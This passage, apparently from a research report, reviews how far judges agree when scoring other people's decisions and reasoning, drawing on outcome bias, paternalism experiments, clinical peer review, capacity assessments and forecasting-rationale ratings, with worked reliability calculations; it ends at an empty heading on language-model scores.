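The result from twenty students has held up in a larger sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart operation case to 692 people online, each of whom read about only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Most participants also thought that the outcome should count, and its average importance rating was above 4 out of 5 in each version of the case. They answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been justifying the rating they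 had just given. Still, builders can't assume that judges share the textbook view that a good decision can turn out badly.

Outcome bias can also make judges look more reliable than they are. For example, judges might score many copies of the operation case, half ending in success and half in failure. If their scores varied as much as the participants' scores in the study by Aiyer and colleagues, the outcome alone would produce an ICC of about 0.18 for a single judge, even though the decisions were identical and only luck differed.

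The simplest way to prevent this is to collect the scores before anyone knows the outcome, or to leave the outcome out of what the judges read. The planner's judges could score her conversation in the week she decides. They should also have the facts she had, including any odds, so they don't have to guess. When judges already know the outcome, as in a malpractice case, telling them to ignore it is probably not enough. Baron and Hershey suggest going through the decision again from the decision-maker's position at the time. Aiyer and colleagues cite other work in which drawing attention to people's intentions before the rating reduced the bias.

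### Three standards

Even if all three judges rate the option, they still need a standard for what makes it good. They could use the planner's current values. They could use what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought them through (the full-information standard). Or they could use what they think is good for anyone in her position, whatever she wants.

These standards can give very different scores. If the planner says she wants a more adventurous life and doesn't mind earning less, leaving deserves a 5 by her own values. But if a month at the firm would teach her that most of the work is chasing unpaid invoices, she might prefer to stay, and the full-information score would be a 2. A judge who believes nobody should give up a public pension at forty would give leaving a 1 regardless of what she says or learns.

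The full-information standard is attractive for testing a reflection aid, because it respects people's values but still allows that they can make mistakes. Unfortunately, nobody can observe what the planner would want under those conditions. Builders who use a panel's approval as a substitute are relying on an argument with four premises:

1. There is an answer to what the planner would want with full information and reflection.
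2. The judges know relevant facts that she lacks, and enough about her to apply them.
3. The judges apply her values rather than their own.
4. The judges' remaining mistakes differ, so they mostly cancel out across the panel.

If all this is true, the panel's approval is evidence that she would endorse her decision if she had full information. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the panel approves of decisions that people would not endorse. Suppose it approves of 80% of the decisions that people would endorse and 40% of the others. Its approval then doubles the odds that she would endorse her decision, so an even chance becomes a two-in-three chance. If the panel approves of 60% of both kinds, its approval is no evidence, however closely the judges agree.

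#### Is there an answer, and do the judges know enough?

Some decisions have a clear answer. If the planner is leaving only because she wrongly thinks she can keep her pension, she would change her mind once she knew. Other decisions are closer. A month at the firm might put her off leaving, while a talk with a colleague who regrets having stayed might persuade her to go, and her choice could depend on which came first. A split panel may then be more accurate than a unanimous one.

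The judges probably know more than the planner about how small firms fare and how hard it is to return to public work. But they know far less about her, since they have only what she typed in an hour. A career counsellor could meet her and ask questions, but a judge with a transcript can't find out whether "I'm tired of meetings" is a passing complaint or the main reason she wants to leave.

#### Do judges apply the other person's values?

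The best evidence on this comes from an experiment in *What Motivates Paternalism?* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020), in which 303 people in Cologne decided which options a later participant could choose from. Each option combined a payment that day with a payment six months later, and options that paid more that day paid less in total. One menu offered nothing now and €15 later; €2 now and €12 later; or €4 now and €2 later. The people setting the menu could remove options or just advise against them, and their decisions did not affect their own pay.

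They removed the least patient option 33% of the time, the middle one 12% of the time and the most patient one 5% of the time. In 65% of the cases where they removed something, they said the shorter menu was better for the other person, so most of them seem to have meant well.

What they removed depended on their own preferences. People who were more patient when choosing for themselves imposed more patience on others. Ambuehl and colleagues call this ideals-projective paternalism, and contrast it with people trying to save others from mistakes they make themselves. If participants had been doing that, the impatient ones would have been stricter.

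Ambuehl and colleagues give two possible reasons for projecting one's ideals. People may think that others share their values, or that their own values are right and other people's are wrong. A judge on a panel who mistakenly thinks that the planner cares about security as much as he does is trying to apply the full-information standard and failing, while a judge who thinks that the planner ought to care about security is applying a standard for everyone. Both might give her a 2, and nobody could tell from the score which of them had misunderstood the task. The participants in Cologne did make the first judge's mistake, since they wrongly expected other people's free choices to resemble their own.

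They did take some account of what the other person wanted, though. In one round they learned that the other participant was impatient and happy about it, and in another that the participant was impatient and often regretted it. They were stricter with those who had regrets, lowering the largest early payment they allowed by an average of €0.31, on a menu that went up to €5. This suggests that judges would apply the planner's values somewhat better if they had a statement of those values in her own words. But the effect was modest, and such a statement probably wouldn't remove projection.

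#### Do the mistakes cancel out?

In the Cologne experiment, about 45% of participants restricted choices only in ways that favoured patience, while about 4% did so only in ways that favoured impatience. As with the ratings of faces, a bigger panel would not correct a lean that its members share. People who judge career decisions may similarly lean towards security.

These were small sums in a laboratory, and participants restricted choices rather than scoring them. But those who restricted more were also more likely to support real regulations that would affect only other people, and lighter drinkers gave more support to higher alcohol taxes in a neighbouring country. It therefore seems unsafe to treat a panel's approval as evidence of what someone would want on reflection unless the judges have that person's stated values and clear instructions to use them. The builders could also test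 the argument on a few people by giving them the facts they lacked and time to think, then asking them again.

### Voting on who became wiser

Another approach is to ask people directly whether a change in someone's values was an improvement. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried this with 500 Americans in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They wanted to find values that could guide an AI system's answers to difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant and wrote a "values card" summarising what that person pays attention to in such situations.

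Participants then read stories about fictional people who had moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. They could answer yes, no or not sure. If a majority agreed that one value was wiser than another in a particular context, the researchers drew an arrow between the two. The resulting network, which they call a moral graph, had 85 values and 100 arrows.

In this study, a new value counted as wiser than an old one if someone who learned to choose by it no longer needed the old one, because the new value clarified what really mattered about the old one or balanced it with other important things. The planner might move from "never risk my income" to "keep enough savings to be safe, then take the chance". This definition is close to the full-information standard, since the change has to make sense in terms of what she already cared about.

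However, the participants were judging stories that the AI model GPT-4 had written to make each change look like progress. The model first grouped values that could plausibly be wiser or less wise versions of each other. For each group, it then described what two values had in common, what the person had come to understand about the first value, and how the new one applied. Klingefjord and colleagues say they designed the stories to imply a gain in wisdom because people otherwise find the comparison difficult. They acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to the model's biases.

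Readers could therefore answer "yes" because the new value is wiser, or just because the story is convincing. To find out which, researchers could have the model write an equally good story in which the planner's values change in the opposite direction. In that story, she takes a chance, learns how much her colleagues depended on her steady income and presence, and comes to see security as a way of caring for people. If most readers thought she had become wiser in both stories, their votes would be weak evidence about which value is wiser.

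Another problem with the majority rule is that an arrow looks the same whether 51% or 95% of voters agreed. The rule also amplifies small biases. If good writing wins over 60% of readers whichever way a story runs, a majority of 15 readers will say yes about 79% of the time, and a majority of 101 readers about 98% of the time. Adding voters would then make the researchers more confident in an arrow that came from good storytelling.

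The method of ranking the values also matters. Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them, so that a vote for one value can also count towards a value that people think is even wiser. They tracked a value called "Informed Autonomy", which came from someone with personal experience relevant to the abortion question. As more people took part, it rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. The researchers take its rise as a sign that the process finds expertise. They may be right, but the rise depended on the ranking method.

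About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. This is good evidence that people accept the procedure, but much weaker evidence that the graph's arrows point towards what they would value on reflection.

### Two questions for the same judges

How much people agree can depend heavily on the question. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) needed reference answers for a test of bias in language models, so they asked three people several questions about the same 100 everyday dilemmas. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.92 on which of two actions would be better for a particular person in the story, regardless of what was right, but only 0.32 on which action the person facing the dilemma should choose.

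Pairs of judges gave the same answer 94% to 98% of the time about who would benefit, but 65% to 68% of the time about what to do. A tendency to favor one answer can't explain this gap, because the published figures imply that each pair would have agreed by chance about half the time on both questions.

The judges also chose an action again after reading a negative consequence of each option, and kappa rose by only 0.04, to 0.36. With 100 dilemmas and three judges, a change that small could easily be chance, and one consequence per option is not full information. But we might have expected a larger rise if missing facts had been the main reason for the disagreement. The judges seem more likely to have given different weight to the same considerations.

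In one of the dilemmas, a teacher sees a close friend, also a teacher, bullying students. The friend is better off if the teacher stays silent, but the majority thought the teacher should report the bullying. The judges here assessed the benefit to the friend rather than to the teacher making the decision, and that benefit was obvious. Whether the planner would benefit from leaving her job is in doubt, so her builders shouldn't expect a kappa of 0.92 from asking "Is this good for her?"

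A narrower question can still help, and physicians who assess patients' capacity to decide also seem to agree more when researchers give them explicit legal standards. But narrowing a question can raise agreement by changing what is being asked. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the person described plays a bad role and the ethically right action is not the one that benefits them. A researcher who kept only the question with the higher kappa would learn who gains from an action, but not whether it should be taken.

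### Counting reasons instead of judging depth

In *Thinking Assistants*, a study of reflection aids, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) asked 80 people whether professional success or work-life balance mattered more for their next five years. Some wrote their thoughts in a blank text box, while others talked to a chatbot that asked questions, gave advice or did both. Crowd workers then analysed the texts without knowing which group each person was in. The researchers reportedly replaced the question of whether a person's decision was profound with a count of statements that contained reasoning, and kappa reached 0.71.

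By most scales, 0.71 is good agreement. But "profound" described the decision, while the count measures only how much reasoning there is. A person who writes "I made myself ill from overwork once and I won't do it again" has given one reason, and it may be enough. Another might give six reasons that all amount to wanting to impress their parents. The planner could give nine good reasons for leaving without having asked to see the firm's accounts.

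The count doesn't use any of the three standards either. A coder can count a reason without knowing whether it is true, whether the person cares about it or whether it would matter to anyone else, which is part of why coders can agree on the count.

The count may also partly reflect what the chatbot did. Someone answering questions will probably state more reasons than someone reading advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues found more reflective thinking with the chatbot that asked questions and gave advice than with the one that only asked questions. But a chatbot with expert knowledge could also prompt people to repeat its reasons as their own.

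Counting reasons is still useful for finding people who have hardly reflected. Before using the count for anything else, the builders of an aid could ask a few judges to read a sample of conversations closely and rate their depth, then check whether the ratings rise with the count. They should be especially careful about using the count to evaluate the aid, since an aid could raise it by asking the planner "Why else?" until she ran out of answers.

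## How far clinicians agree about treatment decisions and patients' capacity to decide

Medicine has the longest record of experts scoring other people's decisions. For decades, hospitals and researchers have asked clinicians to read the records of patients they have never met and judge how well a colleague treated them. In the usual method, structured implicit review, the reviewer rates each phase of the case on a form, then gives an overall score based on professional judgment rather than a checklist.

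Judging the city planner's decision is similar to reviewing a clinical case, but harder. Clinicians who review a case have much the same training, can often look up which treatments work, and seldom have to guess whether the patient wanted to get better.

### Peer review of care

Goldman's 1992 review, *The Reliability of Peer Assessments of Quality of Care*, pooled earlier studies and found an average weighted kappa of 0.31, according to *An instrument for quality assurance in work capacity evaluation*. That is only "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale. A later systematic review by Lilford and colleagues found kappas from 0.32 to 0.70, so reviewers evidently agree much more about some things than others.

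Clinicians seem to agree more about what happened to a patient than about how well other clinicians treated them. *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997) tested this with the records of 313 frail older people at eight sites of a US managed care programme. The researchers randomly assigned 180 of the records to pairs of reviewers, made up of two geriatricians, two geriatric nurse practitioners, or one of each. Reviewers rated the process of care (how well the clinicians managed the patient) and its outcome (how the patient fared), both overall and for each of eight conditions, such as arthritis. Five of the outcome ratings but none of the process ratings had a reliability above 0.40, the boundary between poor and fair on Cicchetti's scale.

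The researchers found three causes for the poor process figures. Reviewers could not tell better-managed cases from worse-managed ones, some reviewers were consistently harsher or more generous than others, and scores differed systematically between physicians and nurse practitioners. The last two are differences in leniency, which researchers can estimate and subtract if each reviewer scores enough cases. The first is harder to correct, because adjusting the scores cannot separate good cases from bad ones if the reviewers did not distinguish them.

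Nurses and physicians also differed when they read the same records. According to *Health Care Quality*, a bulletin from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, their agreement was fair to moderate about complications but only a little better than chance about the quality of care.

That isn't a reason to score outcomes instead, since an outcome also depends on luck and on how ill the patient was. The builders of a reflection aid could get excellent agreement among judges on whether the planner still had a job after a year, but they would learn very little about how well the aid had helped her think.

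Reviewers' difficulty in telling cases apart is clearest in a study that measured each source of variation. In *Profiling Quality of Care*, Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004) had 12 reviewers carry out 496 reviews of 70 patients' records from the US Veterans Affairs health system. In each review, the reviewers scored a year of care from 1 to 6. Evidence about treatment was well developed for hypertension and diabetes, but thinner for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and a mixed group of acute illnesses. The table gives the study's variances.

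| Source of variation | Hypertension | Diabetes | COPD | Acute illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer (leniency) | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Patient (real differences in care, as reviewers on average see them) | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Noise (everything else) | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.03 |
| Patient share of the total, or reliability of one review | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

A single review was much more reliable for hypertension than for COPD because care varied more among the hypertension patients. Reviewers disagreed about equally for the two conditions. Reviewer variance and noise add up to 0.87 for hypertension and 0.84 for COPD, so two reviewers would typically differ by about one point in either case. If care for hypertension had varied as little as care for COPD, the reliability would have been 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.87), or 0.26, the same as for COPD. For the acute illnesses,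 the noise was larger as well.

Doctors may treat COPD more uniformly than hypertension, or the evidence on hypertension may lead reviewers to look for the same things, so that good and bad care stand out. Hofer and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, though the variances fit both. If they are right, career decisions would probably be hard to rate consistently, because judges have no body of evidence on what a well-managed resignation looks like.

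### Preventable deaths

*Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001) drew on 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven Veterans Affairs hospitals. The sample excluded patients admitted for comfort care and those with advanced cancer. Physicians rated whether better care would have prevented each death, on a five-point scale from "definitely yes" to "definitely not". The ICC for their ratings was 0.34.

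Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, reanalysed these reviews together with 653 reviews of 191 deaths in the UK. They estimated the reliability of a single review at 0.23 for the American deaths and 0.27 for the British ones. The Spearman-Brown formula converts 0.23 for a single review to 0.37 for the average of two, so the earlier figure of 0.34 may well describe a pair of reviews rather than one.

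In the British data, 27% of the variation in scores came from differences between cases and 14% from differences in reviewers' leniency. The remaining 58% combines pattern differences, which are a reviewer's stable tendency to rank particular cases differently from other reviewers, and occasion error, which is the change in a reviewer's score when they review the same case again. The two can't be separated because no reviewer assessed the same death twice. The reviewers also estimated preventability on a scale from 0 to 100, but this finer scale was no more reliable than the five-step one.

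Noise like this also distorts the count of bad cases. In about 9% of the British reviews, the reviewer judged the death probably or definitely preventable. When Manaseki-Holland and colleagues used a statistical model to remove the effects of reviewers' leniency and noise, fewer than 1% of deaths were still in those categories. If preventable deaths are rare and scores are noisy, many of the worst scores will go to ordinary cases that happened to be assigned to a harsh reviewer. The builders of a reflection aid would have the same problem if they counted the decisions that a single judge scored 1 out of 5.

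However, the model is designed to estimate the average reviewer's opinion, so if one physician in five notices a fatal drug interaction that the others miss, it will attribute most of that physician's disagreement to noise.

#### How many reviews would be enough?

The wider literature gives similar figures. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates*, found 23 studies from 1985 to 2017. Nine reported the reliability of reviewers' judgments about whether a death was preventable, with values from 0.10 to 0.50 and a median of 0.33. The highest value came from reviews of 79 deaths at one American teaching hospital. The five larger studies from the last ten years of the period had a median of 0.27, so there is no sign that reviewers improved over time.

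These kappas are low partly because reviewers consider few deaths preventable, and kappa tends to be low when most cases get the same rating. But the disagreement can still do harm. Suppose two reviewers read the records of 1,000 deaths, each calls 50 of them preventable, and their kappa is 0.33. They will agree on about 94% of the deaths, but the second reviewer will call preventable only about 18 of the 50 deaths that the first does. If the first reviewer blames a surgeon for one of those 50 deaths, there is roughly a 64% chance that the second will clear the surgeon.

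Rearranging the Spearman-Brown formula gives the number of reviews a case needs. If one review has reliability r and the average must reach reliability R:

number of reviews = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

If the reliability of a single review (r) is 0.35, which Manaseki-Holland and colleagues take as typical, reaching a reliability of 0.8 requires 0.52 / 0.07 = 7.4 reviews, so 8 in practice. Reaching 0.9, which testing experts often recommend when the consequences are serious, takes 17. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues note that hospitals, licensing boards and courts commonly use far fewer. If r were 0.5, 4 reviews would be enough for 0.8 and 9 for 0.9.

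Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, had four physicians rate the preventability of each of 480 deaths from 0 to 100. Four-fifths of the ratings were exactly 0. The ICC for a single reviewer was 0.14, which implies that each death would need 25 reviews for their average to reach a reliability of 0.8. The paper also reports a reliability of 0.68 for the average of four reviewers, but an ICC of 0.14 gives only 0.39 under the Spearman-Brown formula. The two reported figures therefore probably come from different kinds of calculation, and the 0.68 alone would make agreement seem much better than it was.

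Even 17 reviews would accurately estimate only what reviewers in general think. In all these studies, every patient had died and the reviewers knew it, so outcome bias probably made them harsher. That bias could raise all the scores without producing any disagreement, and adding reviewers would not remove it.

Comparing groups is easier than judging individuals, because researchers can average over cases as well as reviewers, but it still takes careful design. In 2015 the UK government planned to rank English hospitals by having reviewers assess 2,000 deaths a year. Abel and Lyratzopoulos (2015), in *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review*, considered the plan unsuitable for classifying hospitals, partly because it is hard to tell whether any one death was avoidable.

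From the one study that allowed an estimate, Manaseki-Holland and colleagues calculated that distinguishing between hospitals could take 200 to 300 reviews at each. Reliability depends heavily on how those reviews are divided up. It was 0.78 with ten reviews of each of 20 deaths, but only 0.48 with two reviews of each of 100 deaths. This is probably because differences in leniency mostly average out across ten reviewers but not across two, however many records they read. If a trial comparing two versions of a reflection aid sent all the conversations from one version to one pair of judges and all those from the other to a different pair, a more generous pair could easily make its version look better.

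#### What does "preventable" mean?

Reviewers in these studies typically had one to three days of training. Where Manaseki-Holland and colleagues could find out what the training covered, it dealt with the form, practice cases and pitfalls such as hindsight, but did not define preventability. In the largest nationally representative review in England, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, found only moderate reliability despite training, a standard form and access to expert advice. (Researchers have also developed training for people who review reports on fitness for work, as in *Development and evaluation of a standardized peer-training*.)

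A study at a Dutch hospital provides some evidence that the missing definition matters. At Maastricht, a specialist presents the record of a patient who has died to a committee, which decides whether there was an adverse event, meaning harm caused by care rather than by the illness, and whether it was potentially preventable. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) had the committee judge 50 of its old cases again without seeing its earlier verdicts. Kappa between the two rounds was 0.64 for whether an adverse event had occurred, but only 0.32 for whether it was preventable.

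Much seemed to depend on who presented the case. Kappa for preventability was 0.64 when the same specialist presented it both times and 0.03 when a different specialist presented it the second time. The samples were tiny. Going by the paper's counts, the committee repeated its verdict on 10 of 12 events with the same presenter and on 5 of 11 with a new one. (The paper reports 57% agreement for the same-presenter group, but that must be a mistake, because kappa can't be higher than the proportion of agreement.) Specialists may also have remembered some of their own cases.

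If the pattern is real, each specialist had a fairly stable idea of what counts as preventable, but their ideas differed. One specialist might ask whether any doctor could have saved the patient, and another whether a competent doctor on a busy night would have. Klein and colleagues blame the disagreement on the lack of a clear definition, and cite an earlier experiment in which discussion between pairs of reviewers hardly improved agreement across pairs. A committee of specialists could also behave more like a single judge who changed from week to week than like a panel.

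#### When agreement is "significant"

Anaesthesia looks like an exception. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports of serious mishaps from a national database. They agreed (P < 0.0001) about whether the care was appropriate, whether there was human error and whether better monitoring would have prevented the mishap. Neither their type of practice nor their years of experience appeared to affect agreement. The researchers concluded that anaesthesiology was very well placed to develop widely recognised standards of care.

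A P value gives the probability of seeing at least this much agreement if the judges' answers didn't depend on what was in the reports. It doesn't measure how much the judges agree. Hardly anyone believes that trained doctors ignore what is in the reports, so ruling that out shows little.

Statistical significance is especially easy to reach with so many judges. If all 42 anaesthesiologists answered a yes-or-no question about all 48 reports, there would be 861 pairs of judges per report. By the standard formula for Fleiss' kappa, a value of about 0.02 would then be enough for P < 0.0001. The same P value would therefore fit a kappa of 0.7 or one too low to be of practical use. The anaesthesiologists may have agreed far better than 0.02, and specific errors in a technical field may well be easier to judge than a year of general care.

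### Whether a patient is able to decide

Doctors also have to judge whether patients can make their own decisions about treatment, an ability called capacity or competence. A patient who lacks it may lose the right to decide. Assessors usually consider whether the patient understands the relevant facts, appreciates what they mean for their own situation, can reason about the options and can express a choice. They are not supposed to judge the choice itself, so a patient may refuse an operation that almost everyone else would accept and still have capacity. Assessing capacity is therefore more like scoring the planner's reasoning than scoring her decision to leave.

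Marson and colleagues (1997), in *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease*, showed five physicians videotapes of 16 healthy older people and 29 people with mild Alzheimer's disease answering a standard set of questions about consenting to treatment. The physicians, all experienced in assessing patients with dementia, did not know who had a diagnosis. They judged each person competent or incompetent without being given a legal standard.

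The physicians agreed 98% of the time about the healthy group. They agreed 56% of the time about the patients, with a kappa of 0.14, which was not significantly different from chance. The paper gives a kappa of 1.00 for the healthy group, but that would require perfect agreement, so the 98% is the safer figure. In seven of the ten pairs of physicians, the two physicians' judgments of the patients differed significantly, which suggests that some applied a stricter standard of competence than others.

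The physicians agreed about the healthy people, whose capacity was obvious, but disagreed about the patients, who might need an assessment. Combining the two groups into a single agreement figure would have hidden this difference. Similarly, a few terrible decisions in a test set can hide judges' inability to rank the sensible ones.

#### Naming the standard

In a second study, *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency in patients*, Marson and colleagues (2000) again had five experienced physicians judge videotaped assessments. This time the physicians judged each person under each of several legal standards for competence before giving their personal verdict. The table compares their agreement about people with Alzheimer's disease in the two studies.

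| Judgment | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1997: personal judgment, no standard named | 56% | 0.14 |
| 2000: personal judgment, after applying legal standards | 76% | 0.48 |
| 2000: understands the treatment situation and choices | Between 67% and 84% | 0.57 |
| 2000: gives rational reasons for the choice | Between 67% and 84% | 0.39 |

Percentage agreement in the second study was highest, at 84%, on the easiest standard, which requires only that the patient show a choice. This standard was not among those with a kappa significantly above chance, perhaps because nearly every patient met it. Agreement was lowest, at 67%, on whether the patient appreciated the consequences of the choice. Judging this probably requires more interpretation than checking whether someone can repeat what the doctor said. It is also the standard closest to what the planner's judges would most like to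 know.

Marson and colleagues suggest that physicians judge competence more consistently when they know the specific legal standards. This is plausible because the physicians treated the standards as separate questions, and their personal judgments of competence were most closely related to whether patients understood the situation and could give reasons. Someone who has just answered those questions is less likely to rely on a general impression.

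But the two studies are not a controlled test of the instructions, because the interviews and patients also differed. The second study's interview used two medical scenarios designed to test the legal standards, so the tapes may have contained clearer evidence. All the patients in the first study had mild Alzheimer's disease, while 11 of the 21 in the second had moderate disease and were probably easier to judge.

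The change in patients could explain the whole rise in percentage agreement. If the physicians in the second study agreed 95% of the time about the 11 patients with moderate disease and still only 56% of the time about the ten with mild disease, their average would be (11 × 95% + 10 × 56%) / 21, or 76%. The second study found that same figure for personal judgments, and the published averages don't rule this explanation out. To measure the effect of naming a standard, researchers would have to show the same tapes to two randomly chosen groups of physicians and give the standards to only one group.

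#### Which judges, and on which day?

In a larger set of judgments, agreement depended greatly on which judges were compared. Five experienced consultation psychiatrists judged 555 videotaped interviews with 188 people who had Alzheimer's disease. The interviews concerned the patients' ability to appoint someone to make research decisions for them and to consent to trials of a new drug and of brain surgery. Kappa was between 0.40 and 0.45 for the group as a whole, but ranged from 0.17 to 0.64 for individual pairs of psychiatrists.

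With the same kind of patients and the same instructions, a researcher would have reported substantial agreement after recruiting only the pair who agreed most, but slight agreement after recruiting only the pair who agreed least. Panels of two or three are common in such studies, so some of the difference between published kappas probably comes from who was on the panel.

Part of the disagreement arose because some psychiatrists found people incapable more readily than others. The psychiatrists were also only moderately consistent when they judged the same interview again, which limits how well they could agree with each other. Judging whether someone can consent to research was also fairly new to them, so their standards may have been less settled than for ordinary treatment.

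Di Fazio, Morena and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent in mental health settings*, studied 34 outpatients with schizophrenia in Rome. A psychiatrist, a forensic psychiatrist, a geriatrician, an anaesthetist and a specialist in legal medicine each interviewed the patients and rated four abilities, such as understanding and reasoning, from 0 to 100. The ratings varied greatly between the specialists. They also correlated weakly or non-significantly with the results of a new structured interview, which correlated well with an established one.

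The study's design may have exaggerated this disagreement, because each specialist held a separate, unstructured interview and acted out a situation from his or her own field. A patient who had taken antipsychotic drugs for years might follow a conversation about them but not one about anaesthesia. Two specialists could then give that patient different scores and both be right about what they saw. This explanation doesn't apply to the physicians and psychiatrists who watched the same videotapes.

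The patients were also fairly similar, because the study included only people in a stable condition who had no legal guardian. This would tend to lower the correlations between specialists. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the results of the two structured interviews agreed on how the same patients differed. Asking everyone the same questions probably helped. But the results can agree because the interviews cover similar topics, so their agreement does not prove that either interview identifies who should lose the right to decide.

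As non-physicians take on capacity assessments, researchers need to know whether professions apply the same threshold. *Project DECIDE II*, a trial of support for people with dementia who are considering an advance directive (instructions about their future care), includes two studies of this question. In one, physicians or psychotherapists will give a second opinion on recorded assessments by dementia care managers. In the other, nursing professionals and experts will read the criteria for capacity and then judge the same written case of a person with mild dementia. Using a single written case removes the differences between interviews that complicated the study in Rome, but the result could depend heavily on how close that one person is to the borderline.

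## How far judges agree about the quality of reasoning

When clinicians disagree about how well a colleague treated a patient, researchers usually can't find out who was right. Forecasts can be checked, because the event eventually either happens or doesn't. If judges score the reasoning behind thousands of forecasts, researchers can measure how well the judges agree and whether the reasoning they prefer goes with better forecasts. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, using records from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015.

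### Forecasters rating other forecasters

Participants in the tournament gave probabilities for questions such as whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014, and could add a written explanation, called a rationale. In the last season, forecasters on a second platform read some of these rationales as tips and rated how useful each one was from 1 to 5. These raters had already made forecasts on the same questions, so they knew the subject. They could not see the probability that went with each rationale.

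The rating scale referred to CHAMPS KNOW, a checklist from the tournament's training in which each letter stands for a good habit. CHAMPS covers looking at comparable past cases, searching for the right information, adjusting forecasts as evidence changes, using mathematical models, reviewing past errors and choosing where to spend effort. KNOW covers the politics: key players, norms, other perspectives and wildcards. A rating of 1 meant the rationale did not use the checklist, and a 5 meant it integrated the checklist very well. Each rating therefore combined ten habits and usefulness in a single number.

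Karvetski and colleagues kept 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales, leaving out very short rationales and those with fewer than three ratings. They measured agreement within each of the 850 pairs of raters who had rated at least 100 of the same rationales. The average kappa was 0.24 and the average correlation was 0.33.

When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to two categories (1 to 3, and 4 or 5), kappa fell to 0.12. Merging might have been expected to raise it, since some disagreements on the full scale are only a point apart. Raters agreed on 68.6% of rationales after the merge, but a kappa of 0.12 implies that they would have agreed on about 64% by chance. Perhaps some raters gave a 4 much more readily than others, in which case the cut turned differences in leniency into outright disagreements. Merging also discarded information, such as when two raters had both given a 1 rather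 than a 3.

### A reliable average that barely predicts accuracy

The average rating can be reliable even when pairs of raters agree little. Each rationale had 11.2 ratings on average, and the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of an average of that many ratings at 11.2 × 0.33 / (1 + 10.2 × 0.33), or about 0.85.

The true figure is probably somewhat lower. Some rationales had only three ratings, and a correlation between two raters ignores differences in their leniency, which add noise when different people rate different rationales. But the average rating can't have been mostly noise, because a statistical model's predictions from features of the text correlated with it at 0.74. Sampling error aside, a score's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, so the reliability must have been at least 0.74 squared, or about 0.55.

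Yet the average rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast, so the ratings accounted for about half of one percent of the variation in accuracy. More raters would hardly have helped. If the reliability was 0.85, even a perfectly reliable average would have had a correlation of only 0.08 (0.07 / √0.85).

Part of the problem is that the accuracy of a single forecast depends heavily on luck. Karvetski and colleagues compared each forecast's squared error with that of the crowd (the median of the previous 11 forecasts). Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and a forecaster correctly says 10% while the crowd says 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the squared errors are 0.01 and 0.04, so the forecaster beats the crowd by 0.03. If it does happen, the errors are 0.81 and 0.64, so the forecaster loses by 0.17. The forecaster beats the crowd by 0.01 on average,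 but the better forecast scores worse one time in ten.

Averaging over many forecasts removes much of this luck. Among the 141 forecasters with at least ten rated rationales, the correlation between a forecaster's average rating and accuracy over the season was 0.40, so the ratings did contain information about who forecasts well. However, season-long accuracy also depends on updating forecasts as news comes in. Some of the rise from 0.07 may therefore reflect that raters preferred the work of diligent people, who would also have updated more often.

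The ratings were mostly useful for identifying poor individual forecasts. Accuracy rose with the rating among the lowest-rated third of rationales, but not within the middle or top third. If ratings of the city planner's conversation work the same way, a very low average might be a useful warning, but the difference between a 3.5 and a 4.5 might mean nothing.

### What the raters rewarded

Longer rationales got higher ratings. The square root of the number of words had a correlation of 0.62 with the average rating but −0.03 with the accuracy of the forecast. (With the square root, 50 extra words count for more in a short rationale than in a long one, which fits how the raters behaved better than the plain word count does.)

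Otherwise, the raters' preferences were mostly sensible. They gave higher ratings to rationales with facts, concrete details and attention to timing, all of which were associated with better forecasts, and lower ratings to rationales that relied on gut feelings or oversimplified. But they gave the features the wrong weights. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast once the researchers controlled for the other features, yet it barely affected the ratings.

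A shared liking for length also makes raters agree more. If the average rating has a reliability of 0.85 and a correlation of 0.62 with length, then about 45% of the variance the raters shared is associated with length (0.62² / 0.85). Two raters who agreed about nothing else would still correlate at about 0.15, nearly half of the 0.33 that Karvetski and colleagues found. Longer rationales tend to contain more facts, so the raters were not responding only to length. But length still had the largest weight of any feature when the researchers held the others constant.

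The raters weren't necessarily wrong to favor longer rationales, since they were asked how useful each one was to them as a tip, and a longer one gives a reader more to use. But it would be a mistake to treat usefulness to a reader as a measure of whether the forecast was good. The builders of a reflection aid could easily make a similar mistake. If an aid kept the planner typing for two hours, judges might well score her reasoning higher than if another aid had helped her see the main issue in ten minutes, because the transcript would be longer.

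### Scores from language models

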